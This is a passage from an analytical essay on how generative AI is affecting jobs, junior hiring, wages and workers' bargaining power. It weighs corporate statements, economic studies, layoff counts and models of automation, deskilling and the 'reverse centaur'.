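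Among the buyers, JPMorgan gave the clearest numbers. It told investors in 2025 that it expected its operations staff to fall by about 10 per cent over five years while the business grew by more than 25 per cent. At the current ratio of staff to business, 25 per cent growth would require 125 people for every 100 employed now. The bank expects to manage with 90, which is 28 per cent fewer than 125. Most of that reduction would be people it never hires, whom a count of layoffs would miss. The bank also told investors that it might have to manage the effects of AI displacement on morale and retention, which suggests it still worries about staff leaving.

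Other quotations in the report prove less than the staff suggest. Their summary quotes UnitedHealth as boasting that AI "will direct over half of our calls". In the full sentence, which they print later, the AI directs calls "to the best resource", so it may only be choosing who answers. They also shorten Amazon's statement in the summary. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce, but he also expected more people in other types of jobs and said it was hard to know the net effect. For Meta and Microsoft, the staff put general remarks about investing in AI next to layoffs and executive pay. The remarks don't mention jobs, and placing them there suggests a connection that the staff have not shown.

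Anthropic builds AI and also uses it, as a buyer would. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, worked six hours there for every hour worked by employees. Junior positions had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, and managers were putting more weight on judgement and autonomy than on technical expertise. The falling share doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic hired fewer juniors, and nothing in the study suggests hostility to them. But their share fell even at a company that says it wants workers to benefit.

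### The forecast of nearly 100 million lost jobs

The staff's best-known number, 97 million jobs lost, is calculated from a chatbot's ratings. The staff took 15,638 task descriptions, covering 774 occupations, from a federal database. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether AI and automated machines could do each task within ten years, fully, partially, with human involvement or not at all. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks double, and converted the score into a percentage of jobs lost. They then multiplied each percentage by the number of people in that occupation in 2023 and added up the results.

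The weakest step is inferring job losses from the share of tasks that machines could do. Suppose an occupation has three core tasks and two supplementary ones, and the chatbot rates only one core task and both supplementary ones as fully automatable. Core tasks count double, so the score is four out of eight, or 50 per cent. But someone still has to do the other two core tasks, and if these fill most of the week, an employer can dismiss hardly anyone. The formula leaves out how long each task takes, what the machines cost, and whether a cheaper service would attract more customers. According to the staff's table, 40 per cent of registered nurses would lose their jobs, but hospitals could instead use the saved time to give patients more attention.

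Even with better ratings, this method could show only which jobs contain tasks that machines might do. That would help decide where to look for problems. The method can't show what employers want, because the staff assumed the motive in their forecast, which they described as a future in which corporations "decide to aggressively push forward with artificial labor".

The forecast also depends heavily on robots. Four of the five largest job losses are among fast-food workers, hand labourers, shop assistants and shelf stockers. Their work is mostly physical or face to face, so a language model alone could not do most of it.

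### What Anthropic expects

Anthropic's own economists expect office workers to suffer most. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. It describes three possible paths to 2030 for the United States, all of which shift income from workers to investors. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and barely affects unemployment. In the extreme one, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work, unemployment reaches almost 12 per cent and white-collar employment falls by more than 20 per cent, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

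In the extreme scenario, labour's share of national income falls from 60 per cent to 45.2 per cent, while the economy grows 32.4 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, emphasises that workers' total income is therefore about the same as it would have been without AI. If national income without AI would have been 100, workers would have received 60. With AI, they receive 45.2 per cent of 132.4, which is also about 60.

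Tabarrok is right about the total, but owners receive the entire gain. Their income rises from 40 to almost 73, while labour income stays at 60 and is divided differently among workers. The wages of people who began in cognitive jobs end up 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, and almost 18 per cent of these people are unemployed. The calculation may also be too optimistic, because the model leaves out recessions and financial crises and, as Fortune (2026) notes, does not account for whether anyone can afford to buy what the economy can produce.

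The economists assign no probabilities to these scenarios, so the extreme one is not Anthropic's forecast, let alone its business plan. It does show that the company knows its product could have this result. That is different from wanting it, though the difference may matter little to someone who loses her job.

Executives have said much the same in public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and Ford's Jim Farley predicted that it would eliminate half of all white-collar jobs in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that he did not yet see a significant effect on the American labour market. Defenders of the industry take the warnings as a sign of good faith, since a company at war with workers would be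 unlikely to announce its plans. But a warning that Claude could replace half of a company's junior staff also advertises Claude to employers.

Proposals to share the gains are somewhat better evidence of good intentions. Anthropic says in *Scenarios for our Economic Future* that it is committed to a transition that benefits society, "including workers", and its policy framework covers what to do if the link between work and income breaks. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, says that very fast growth would give governments options they don't have today. "Policymakers should get ready to spend," he told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026).

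In the extreme scenario, owners would certainly have enough money to return workers' share to 60 per cent. This would take a transfer of about 20, or 27 per cent of what owners receive. But Clark's remark leaves it to governments to collect the money, and Anthropic has not promised to hand over such a share if governments fail to collect it. A transfer would also leave workers with less bargaining power than a wage does, because people can bargain over a wage by threatening to stop work, and they have no similar threat to make over a benefit.

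### Does it matter what owners want?

Suppose two translation agencies each charge $100 for a job that costs them $95. The first starts using AI, which cuts its costs to $75, and lowers its price to $85. The second agency's owner may be fond of her translators, but at $85 she would lose $10 on every job, so she has to buy the software too or lose her customers. The translators lose their work even though neither owner dislikes workers. This is why many Marxists consider the character of billionaires irrelevant.

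Anthropic similarly claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves AI that can improve itself, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company is unusually well protected from ordinary shareholders. Its founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most questions, a trust with no financial stake will choose most of the board, and the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' profits with the interests of the people it affects. If Anthropic still feels it has to race, a company without these protections will find it harder to hold back. The duty to other people is also weaker than it sounds. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so a translator who lost her job to Claude could not.

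Competition explains the layoffs without any malice, but the more fiercely firms compete, the less of the saving their owners keep. The two agencies will keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $80 and their profit is back to $5 a job. The whole saving will then have gone to customers, many of whom are workers. Critics who give up the claim about intent therefore need another reason to expect owners to gain at workers' expense. The few companies that sell AI to the agencies may not compete with each other, in which case the saving goes to their shareholders. Or production may come to depend more on data centres and less on people, so that more income goes to the data centres' owners.

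Intent would still matter if employers were willing to lose money to weaken workers. An employer who only wants to save money will stop buying AI when it costs more than the workers it replaces, but one who wants to break a union may pay extra. David Noble claimed to have found something similar among managers who chose numerical control partly to escape their machinists. The statements from Aurora, JPMorgan and Anthropic contain no such case. They are good evidence that many builders and buyers of AI want to spend less on labour, and that some want to do without particular workers. They contain very little about wanting workers to be weaker, although a company with that aim would have good reason not to mention it to investors.

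If competition is driving the replacement of workers, one company's promise to protect its staff won't achieve much, but a rule that also binds its rivals could. At Harvard in September 2026, McCrory raised the idea of one such rule, a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count when they charge for their models. He compared it to a carbon tax and presented it as a way to discourage excessive automation, according to Zhao Ying (2026), who reported on the event for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Such a tax would raise the cost of replacing people for both translation agencies at once, and it would also raise the price of what McCrory's employer sells.

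## Has AI taken jobs and pay from workers so far?

Generative AI has not caused mass unemployment. The American unemployment rate was 4.1 per cent in October 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT came out, and it had been below 5 per cent since September 2021, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). But employers are hiring fewer young people for the kinds of work that AI does best, and economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused.

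### How output can rise while workers' share falls

Economists often analyse automation by dividing production into tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe a displacement effect, in which workers lose the tasks that a machine takes over. The machine also makes production cheaper, so customers may buy more and employers may need more people for the remaining tasks. New tasks may also appear that people do better than machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call a reinstatement effect. In their model, automation always lowers labour's share of income but can raise or lower workers' total earnings.

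Suppose an economy has an income of 100, split equally among ten tasks. People do six of the tasks, so they receive 60. If a machine takes over one of the six, workers' share drops to 50 per cent. If cheaper production then raises income to 110, workers get 55, which is less than before. If income rises to 130, they get 65, which is more. They break even at 120. If the economy also gains an eleventh task that only people can do, workers again have six tasks, but out of eleven, and at an income of 110 they receive 60, the same as at the start.

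The machine that hurts workers most in this example is just good enough to replace them but adds little to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies. This supports the socialist argument that employers can do plenty of damage with mediocre software. It also means that better AI could be less harmful to workers as a group, if it raises output a great deal and leaves them enough tasks to do.

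Computer programming already looks something like the example. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that the industry's output, minus what it buys from other firms, is rising in the United States and France while its employment is falling. Unless the remaining programmers are getting large pay rises, their share of what the industry earns is falling too.

### What AI can now do

The number of tasks that AI can take over has grown very quickly. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent succeeds if its work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, about twice the score of its own Claude Opus 5.5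 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

That difference can determine whether a client loses or saves money by trying AI first. For example, a company might pay freelancers $500 for each of 100 projects. Having an AI try every project first, at $50 each for the software and for someone to check the result, would cost $5,000. If the AI succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time, the company would save $1,250 in fees and lose $3,750 overall. At 41.3 per cent, it would save $20,650 in fees and come out $15,650 ahead, nearly a third of its freelance bill. It would break even at 10 per cent.

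It is no longer safe to argue, as Bender and Hanna did, that AI can't do the job. They had a good case on freelance projects as late as October 2025, but they would now be wrong about two projects in five. The company in the example doesn't need the AI to succeed at the other three.

A freelance project is easier to hand over to AI than a whole job, though. It comes with a brief and ends with something the client can inspect, whereas an employee often has to work out what needs doing. *Position* (Lee, 2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on work, also notes that firms may not use AI even for tasks it can do well, because they may lack the right data, their rules may forbid it, or their managers may not believe in it. So AI's ability to do a task doesn't prove that employers have adopted it or that anyone has lost a job. But most of the evidence on employment dates from when the software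 was much worse, and the most recent payroll study stops five months before Fable 5.2 came out.

### The missing young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up or take over, and compares the two most exposed groups with the other three.

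Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in the less exposed ones rose by about 10 per cent. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, which is 19 per cent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the less exposed ones. The economists report this as a 19 per cent gap. About half of it is a fall in employment, and the rest is growth that didn't happen. The gap was 15 per cent in the data for July 2025.

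Older workers have fared much better. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent. Total employment in the sample rose by 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The economists conclude that there has been no widespread displacement.

Employers have created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. JPMorgan's plan to grow without replacing everyone who leaves would have the same effect. Shrinking a workforce this way draws little protest, because graduates who are never hired can't go on strike.

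The link to AI is strongest where people hand work over to it. Anthropic publishes figures on whether people use Claude to do a task outright or to help them with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where a larger share of use was to do tasks outright. Where people mostly used Claude for help, there was no such pattern, and employment of workers over 40 grew a little faster. One possible reason is that language models are good at the written knowledge graduates bring from university, and less good at what people learn from years on the job.

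None of this proves that AI caused the gap, as the economists themselves say. Education is one of several other possible causes. Exposed occupations employ a lot of graduates, who may be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations fell from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second version of their sample it fell from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from chance. But this adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect. If AI replaces the sort of knowledge that people learn at university, then employing many graduates is part of what exposes an occupation to it.

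The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that vacancies in exposed jobs peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released, and think it is a mistake to blame AI. Interest rates started to rise that spring. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs has dropped by about 30 points relative to the least exposed since mid-2020, and the first 13 points only cancelled out the boom. The other 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal, which should have ended in late 2022. When they allowed for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates, the result barely changed, but their measure of sensitivity comes mostly from industries that make goods and may be a poor guide to office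 work.

The gap is also much smaller in government surveys than in ADP's records, which come disproportionately from large firms. In the ADP sample, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, it fell by only 2 points, which is within the margin of error. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that in the monthly survey the government uses to measure unemployment, the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds went from not working into the most exposed jobs hardly changed relative to people aged 30 to 49. But that survey is small, and a relative fall of more than a quarter would be within its margin of error.

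AI has probably caused part of the gap. The pandemic and interest rates don't easily explain why the gap was still widening in 2026, or why it is concentrated where people hand tasks over to AI. But the adjustment for education and the government surveys both suggest the true effect could be half the 19 per cent figure, or less.

### Do firms that use AI hire fewer people?

If AI caused the fall in hiring, one might expect the fall to be largest at firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tested this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared people who used chatbots with people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared. The average effect on earnings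 and hours was zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 per cent.

Danish firms were also employing fewer young people in exposed occupations. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had cut back no more than the others.

This is the best evidence against blaming AI, but it has three weaknesses. The data end in December 2024, and even ten months later the best AI agent could complete only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects. A comparison between firms also can't detect a change that affects all of them. If a translation agency's customers start using ChatGPT instead of paying for translations, the agency and its rivals will hire fewer translators whether or not they use AI themselves. The two kinds of workplace weren't fully distinct either, since about 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots on the job even where their employer did nothing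 to promote them.

The Danish survey also found some of the new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo's model depends on. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent of users had taken on new tasks, compared with 8 per cent at workplaces that didn't. Some drafted material with AI, and others checked its output or wrote rules for its use. But these new duties went to people who already had jobs, and it isn't clear that they will lead employers to hire anyone.

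French data show a similar combination of less hiring and stable employment. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the French central bank, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, they estimated 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people were leaving their jobs too, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not clearly differ from that at other firms.

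Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 per cent drop in junior hiring for office jobs, and notes that jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate. That makes it hard to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. The economists Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI and employment weakened considerably once they accounted for working from home, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such weakening when they did much the same with the ADP records.

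In Canada there is less reason to suspect AI. A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that it was responsible for the decline in youth hiring, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Signal49 Research's *AI on the Horizon* notes that Canadian businesses have been hiring less since chatbots became widely available, whether or not the job is exposed to AI. AI is unlikely to be the cause of a decline that includes jobs not exposed to it. The report also notes that almost 90 per cent of firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment. But the Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI are finding it increasingly hard to get work.

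An Irish government report covered by Gizmodo also found that most of the change had come through hiring rather than layoffs, and SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, cites similar results for young workers in Britain. The fall in junior hiring therefore appears beyond one payroll company's data, though the pandemic and rising interest rates, which affected all these countries, could also have caused it.

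### What has happened to pay

There is little sign so far that AI has cut wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI, for either young or older workers. Among people who stayed with the same employer, those in more exposed occupations got slightly smaller rises after inflation. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which make up a large part of earnings in some of the most exposed occupations, so cuts to these kinds of pay would not show up.

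The Danish results are just as unhelpful to anyone who promised workers a reward. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained people to use them, 19 per cent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Their pay didn't rise and their recorded hours didn't fall. If they estimated the savings correctly, their employers were getting more work for the same money. (Humlum and Vestergaard could not check whether profits rose, because their company accounts ended in 2022.)

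French companies expect to keep some of the benefit as well. In a French central bank survey of about 7,000 firms, two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI in early 2026, and 31 per cent of those users had already seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais 2026). Firms expected larger gains and a moderate reduction in jobs over the next three years, but no significant fall in their prices. They don't seem to expect the kind of competition that the two translation agencies face. They could be wrong, and with general inflation a stable price is a modest cut in real terms. But a firm that reduces its payroll, keeps its prices and sells as much as before will spend a smaller share of its revenue on wages.

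### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Companies are much more willing than economists to say that AI has replaced people. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026 and for 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year, or 21 per cent of all cuts announced in that period, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 中财网. The eleven-month figure for AI was 160 per cent higher than in the same months of 2025.

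Over the same period, announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41 per cent, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). The number that employers attributed to AI must have been about 55,000 in January to November 2025, so it rose by nearly 90,000 while all other cuts fell by more than 560,000. Almost half of that fall was in government, which had announced an extraordinary number of cuts in 2025. These figures would look much the same if companies had simply begun to say "AI" where they used to say "restructuring". But technology companies announced 16 per cent more cuts than a year earlier, so some of the increase in AI-related cuts may be real.

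The monthly figures also vary too much to track the spread of a technology. November's AI total was more than 16 times October's. Announcements by a few large companies can cause such a jump, and some of them cover plans lasting years. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, and much of that automation is likely to be in factories and warehouses. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the figures, thought the main change was that insurers and makers of consumer products, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI.

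Even if all these attributions are true, AI accounts for about 13,000 layoffs a month, in a country where employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. But much of AI's effect on jobs doesn't show up in layoffs. PwC's global chairman said that AI had led the accounting firm to drop a plan to hire 100,000 people, according to Gizmodo. Challenger's count doesn't include decisions like this because nobody loses a job.

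Many people suspect that companies are using AI as an excuse for job cuts. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) says that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies they are making for other reasons. They have a motive, since investors would much rather hear that a company is automating than that it hired too many people or is losing customers. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger's firm and the labour data company Lightcast, which is that a plan that attributes job cuts to AI should name the work that AI is changing.

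Many critics, including Chiang, think it supports the class-war critique when employers falsely blame AI for layoffs, even though AI did not take those jobs. The Jacobin article of October 2025 makes the same argument. An employer who can present layoffs as technical progress may face less anger over them, and the remaining workers may work harder for fear of being next.

This belief is reasonable, but if a layoff proves the critics right whether or not AI took over the work, then no layoff could prove them wrong.

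They can avoid this by saying which of the two they mean in each case, since the consequences differ. A company that has really replaced people with AI should be able to keep up its output without refilling their posts. If AI was only an excuse, the posts may well come back, perhaps abroad or at lower pay. Critics also need to show that the excuse left workers worse off than an honest explanation would have, perhaps by letting the company pay less severance or face less resistance. None of the studies above measures this. If the company would have dismissed the same people on the same terms anyway, blaming AI did them no extra harm. The company may also have been lying mainly to its shareholders, not its workers.

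Critics can't count the same layoff both as a job lost to AI and as one that a company falsely blamed on AI. If AI was an excuse for half of the 142,393 cuts that companies attributed to it, it displaced half as many people as they claimed.

### The labour share

Workers' share of American income has been falling for a quarter of a century, and roughly three-fifths of the fall happened at least twelve years before ChatGPT was released. In businesses outside farming, the share averaged about 64 per cent between 1947 and 2000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It had dropped below 58 per cent by late 2010 and was 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began. These comparisons are approximate because the bureau revises its figures. Anthropic's economists start their scenarios from 60 per cent, but that is a share of national income, a different measure.

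Older kinds of automation may have caused some of the fall in labour's share of income. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that over the three decades before their study, machines displaced labour faster than before, especially in manufacturing, while fewer new tasks emerged to offset this. That fits what Marx and Braverman expected of machinery, but these machines were not language models. Other economists emphasise imports and the growing dominance of large firms. Part of the fall may not be real, since Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin estimated in 2013 that about a third of it came from how statisticians divide self-employed people's income between pay and profit.

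The labour share has fallen by more than 10 percentage points since 2000, and the Stanford figures allow a rough estimate of how much generative AI could have contributed. In November 2022, 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations made up fewer than 6 in every 100 employees in the sample. If their number had grown by 10 per cent instead of shrinking by 11, there would now be at most 1.2 more employees for every 100 there were then. Even at average wages, they would add about 1.2 per cent to the total wage bill, or roughly 0.6 of a percentage point to a labour share of 54 per cent.

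These missing workers almost certainly contributed less than 0.6 of a point, because people in their early twenties earn less than average, many of them will have found other work, and AI is unlikely to have caused the whole gap. But the calculation leaves out the profits of companies that sell AI and the chips it runs on. When those profits grow faster than wages, the labour share falls even if nobody loses a job.

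## How can AI weaken workers whom it does not replace?

Most people in the occupations that AI affects most still have their jobs. So does the translator, although her agency's program cut her maximum rate from $50 an hour to $35. Many class-war critics think her situation is far more common than dismissal. They argue that employers use AI to hold down workers' pay, take over their knowledge and watch them more closely. Some also point to the AI industry's own workforce, which includes people who label violent and sexual material for a few dollars a day.

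### The threat of replacement

The translator's example gave only the range in which her pay could fall. Her pay within that range depends on how she and her client split the gain from a deal. Suppose a worker produces 100 a day and could earn 40 elsewhere, while her employer would make nothing without her. Together they gain 60 from a deal. If they split that equally, her wage is 40 plus 30, or 70, and the employer keeps 30.

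Her employer then finds that AI could do her job badly but still leave a profit of 30. A deal with her now gains the two of them only 30, because the employer could make the other 30 without her. Her half is 15, so her wage drops to 55, although nobody has lost a job and the employer hasn't bought the software.

AI may also help her do the work. If it raises her output to 130, the gain from a deal returns to 60 and her wage to 70. Her wage is then 54 per cent of what she produces, down from 70 per cent, and the employer's profit has doubled. But other employers probably have the same software, and if that reduces what she could earn elsewhere to 30, her wage falls to 65.

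| | Output | Worker's fallback | Employer's fallback | Wage | Profit | Wage as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| AI could replace her | 100 | 40 | 30 | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| AI also raises her output | 130 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 60 | 54% |
| Other employers have AI too | 130 | 30 | 30 | 65 | 65 | 50% |

In wage bargaining, each side's fallback is what it would get without a deal. If the worker and her employer split the gains from a deal equally, her wage rises by $5 for every $10 that AI adds to her output, and falls by $5 for every $10 that it adds to her employer's fallback or takes away from hers. A tool that makes her more productive can therefore lower her wage if it adds more to her employer's fallback than to her output.

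Research from before ChatGPT suggests that the threat of automation alone can lower pay. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, combined American survey data with an index of how easily machines could do each job. Wages were lower where the threat was greater, even if employers had not adopted the technology, and this link was stronger where more workers belonged to unions. A worker with no bargaining power earns only what she could get elsewhere, whether or not a machine could replace her, so the threat can lower pay only for workers who have bargained for more. Arnoud's paper is an unpublished manuscript, though, and jobs that are easy to automate may also pay less for other reasons.

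*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) provides the best evidence on generative AI. In American industries that employ many office workers, such as finance, information and professional services, it compares occupations near the top of the range of exposure to language models with occupations near the bottom. By 2025 the median hourly wage, adjusted for inflation, had fallen by 4.9 per cent in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones. The paper found no detectable difference in employment. Advertised pay, which responds faster, had fallen by 8.7 per cent by 2026.

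People in exposed jobs also changed jobs less often. The share who went straight from one job to another each year fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level, but they were no more likely to end up out of work for long. An employer who pays badly therefore loses fewer workers. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, a 10 per cent pay cut would have raised the number of people leaving by about 52 per cent before ChatGPT came out, but by only about 29 per cent afterwards.

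These results fit a decline in workers' alternatives to their current jobs better than an improvement in employers' alternatives to those workers. Azar and colleagues can't tell whether employers want less of this work, employers have become choosier about whom they hire, or workers are struggling to move into less exposed jobs. None of these explanations requires an employer to threaten anyone. The study also measures what language models could do in each occupation, not whether employers use them.

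The size of the effect is uncertain too. When the economists dropped statistical weights meant to make the occupations more comparable, the average wage effect in the government data shrank to about a quarter of its original size. The ADP payroll records show almost no difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Those records cover all industries, and a cut in starting pay takes time to affect the wages of a whole workforce, but these factors don't fully explain why the two studies differ. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* estimates that new hires' earnings fell by about 2.7 per cent in exposed jobs, which is within its margin of error.

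Economists at the investment firm Apollo also found that after 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in occupations highly exposed to AI than in those with low exposure, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026). The Star's *AI isn't taking your job* (2026) quotes the economists' conclusion that employers "are capturing AI productivity gains through wage compression rather than workforce reduction." Slower wage growth alone can't establish that, because it could also occur if customers wanted less of the work and there were no productivity gains to capture.

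The threat of automation may also benefit workers in some ways. In the model of Leduc and Liu (2024), the option to automate weakens workers in wage negotiations, especially in a boom, when they would normally win large pay rises. But *Robots or Workers?*, an earlier version of the paper, adds that the same option makes it more worthwhile for a firm to advertise a job. If more firms do so, workers have more jobs to choose from.

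Lower pay can also save jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that falling wages reduce the saving from automation and so discourage further replacement. Once the translator accepts $35, the agency has nothing to gain by dismissing her. In the paper's extreme case, people keep their jobs but their wages fall almost to the cost of the AI. This is one reason healthy employment figures don't prove that workers are unharmed.

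In a more optimistic reply, *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that when labour's share of output is above a certain level, further automation raises wages even as it lowers the share. They estimate that the United States and 11 other industrialised countries are all above that level, and that the falling share accounted for 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. The same can happen in the bargaining example. If AI raised the worker's output to 150 instead of 130, and her fallback stayed at 40, she would earn 80, more than she did before AI, though only 53 per cent of her output.

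But Autor and Kausik assume a competitive economy, in which employers can't hold wages down by threatening to replace people because another firm will offer more. Their result therefore leaves out the decline in competition for workers in exposed jobs that Azar and colleagues think they have found.

### Deskilling and the reverse centaur

An employer can more easily do without a worker when software can supply the worker's knowledge. The managers Braverman described had to study a job to capture that knowledge, but a language model can be trained on what workers have already produced, such as translations, computer code or records of how they dealt with customers.

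The method is spreading to physical work. In *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, an article for the German site Netzpolitik, Dachwitz (2026) reports that Susana Opazo, a data worker in Chile, has described filming her own housework so that companies can train robots on the recordings. Opazo is paid to record skills that most people have, but a specialist has more to lose if her recordings could train her own replacement.

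Employers were taking advantage of workers' stored know-how before they had language models. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* that when academic workers at Boston University went on strike, much of their course material was already on the university's teaching platform, where replacements could use it to take over their classes. The strikers had made themselves easier to replace by doing their jobs. A model that could draft lessons and mark essays from the same files would make replacing them easier still.

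Some workers seem to understand this danger. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 45 per cent said they held back from AI because they feared becoming replaceable, and 13 per cent admitted pretending to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand. But a worker who holds back alone may only damage her own prospects. Azar and colleagues found that people who listed generative AI skills on their professional profiles had starting pay about 8 to 9 per cent higher than comparable colleagues. But starting pay was falling where these skills became more common. If AI skills cause both effects, each worker has a reason to learn the tools even though all of them would be better paid if nobody did. The economists warn against this reading because falling pay may itself have pushed people to learn the tools.

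Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and critic of the technology industry, offers the best-known image of what AI could do to skilled work. In a lecture published as Pluralistic's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, he uses "centaur" for a person whom a machine assists, such as someone driving a car, and "reverse centaur" for a person who assists a machine. His example of a reverse centaur is an Amazon delivery driver whose van has cameras that track her eyes and mouth, deduct points if she looks the wrong way, and report her if she misses her quota. In his account, she is in the van only because it can't yet drive itself or carry a parcel to the door.

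Doctorow's other example, a hospital that buys AI to read X-rays, is clearer because the same software could produce either kind of centaur. If ten radiologists each read 100 X-rays a day, the hospital could use the AI as a second opinion and ask them to look again whenever it disagreed. Each would then read perhaps 98 a day, and they would miss fewer tumours. Or the hospital could dismiss nine of them and have the tenth approve the AI's readings. She would then have to check 1,000 X-rays in an eight-hour day, or one every 29 seconds instead of one about every five minutes.

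If the AI misses a tumour, the radiologist's signature is on the diagnosis. Doctorow borrows Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for a job like this, where a person takes the blame for a system they can't really control. Elsewhere on his blog, Pluralistic, he applies it to a freelance writer who produced a summer reading guide so large that it would normally have taken dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. Doctorow doesn't know whether anyone told the writer to use AI, but he argues that nobody could have met the schedule without it, or properly checked the result in that time.

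People are bad at staying alert for things that rarely happen. Doctorow notes that American airport screeners are very good at spotting water bottles, which they see all day, but often miss the guns and bombs that government testers smuggle through. Similarly, an AI that makes one mistake in 1,000 X-rays is much safer for patients than one that makes 20, but the radiologist checking it will find it harder to stay alert. Better software solves this problem for her only when it is good enough to work without her, and then she has no job.

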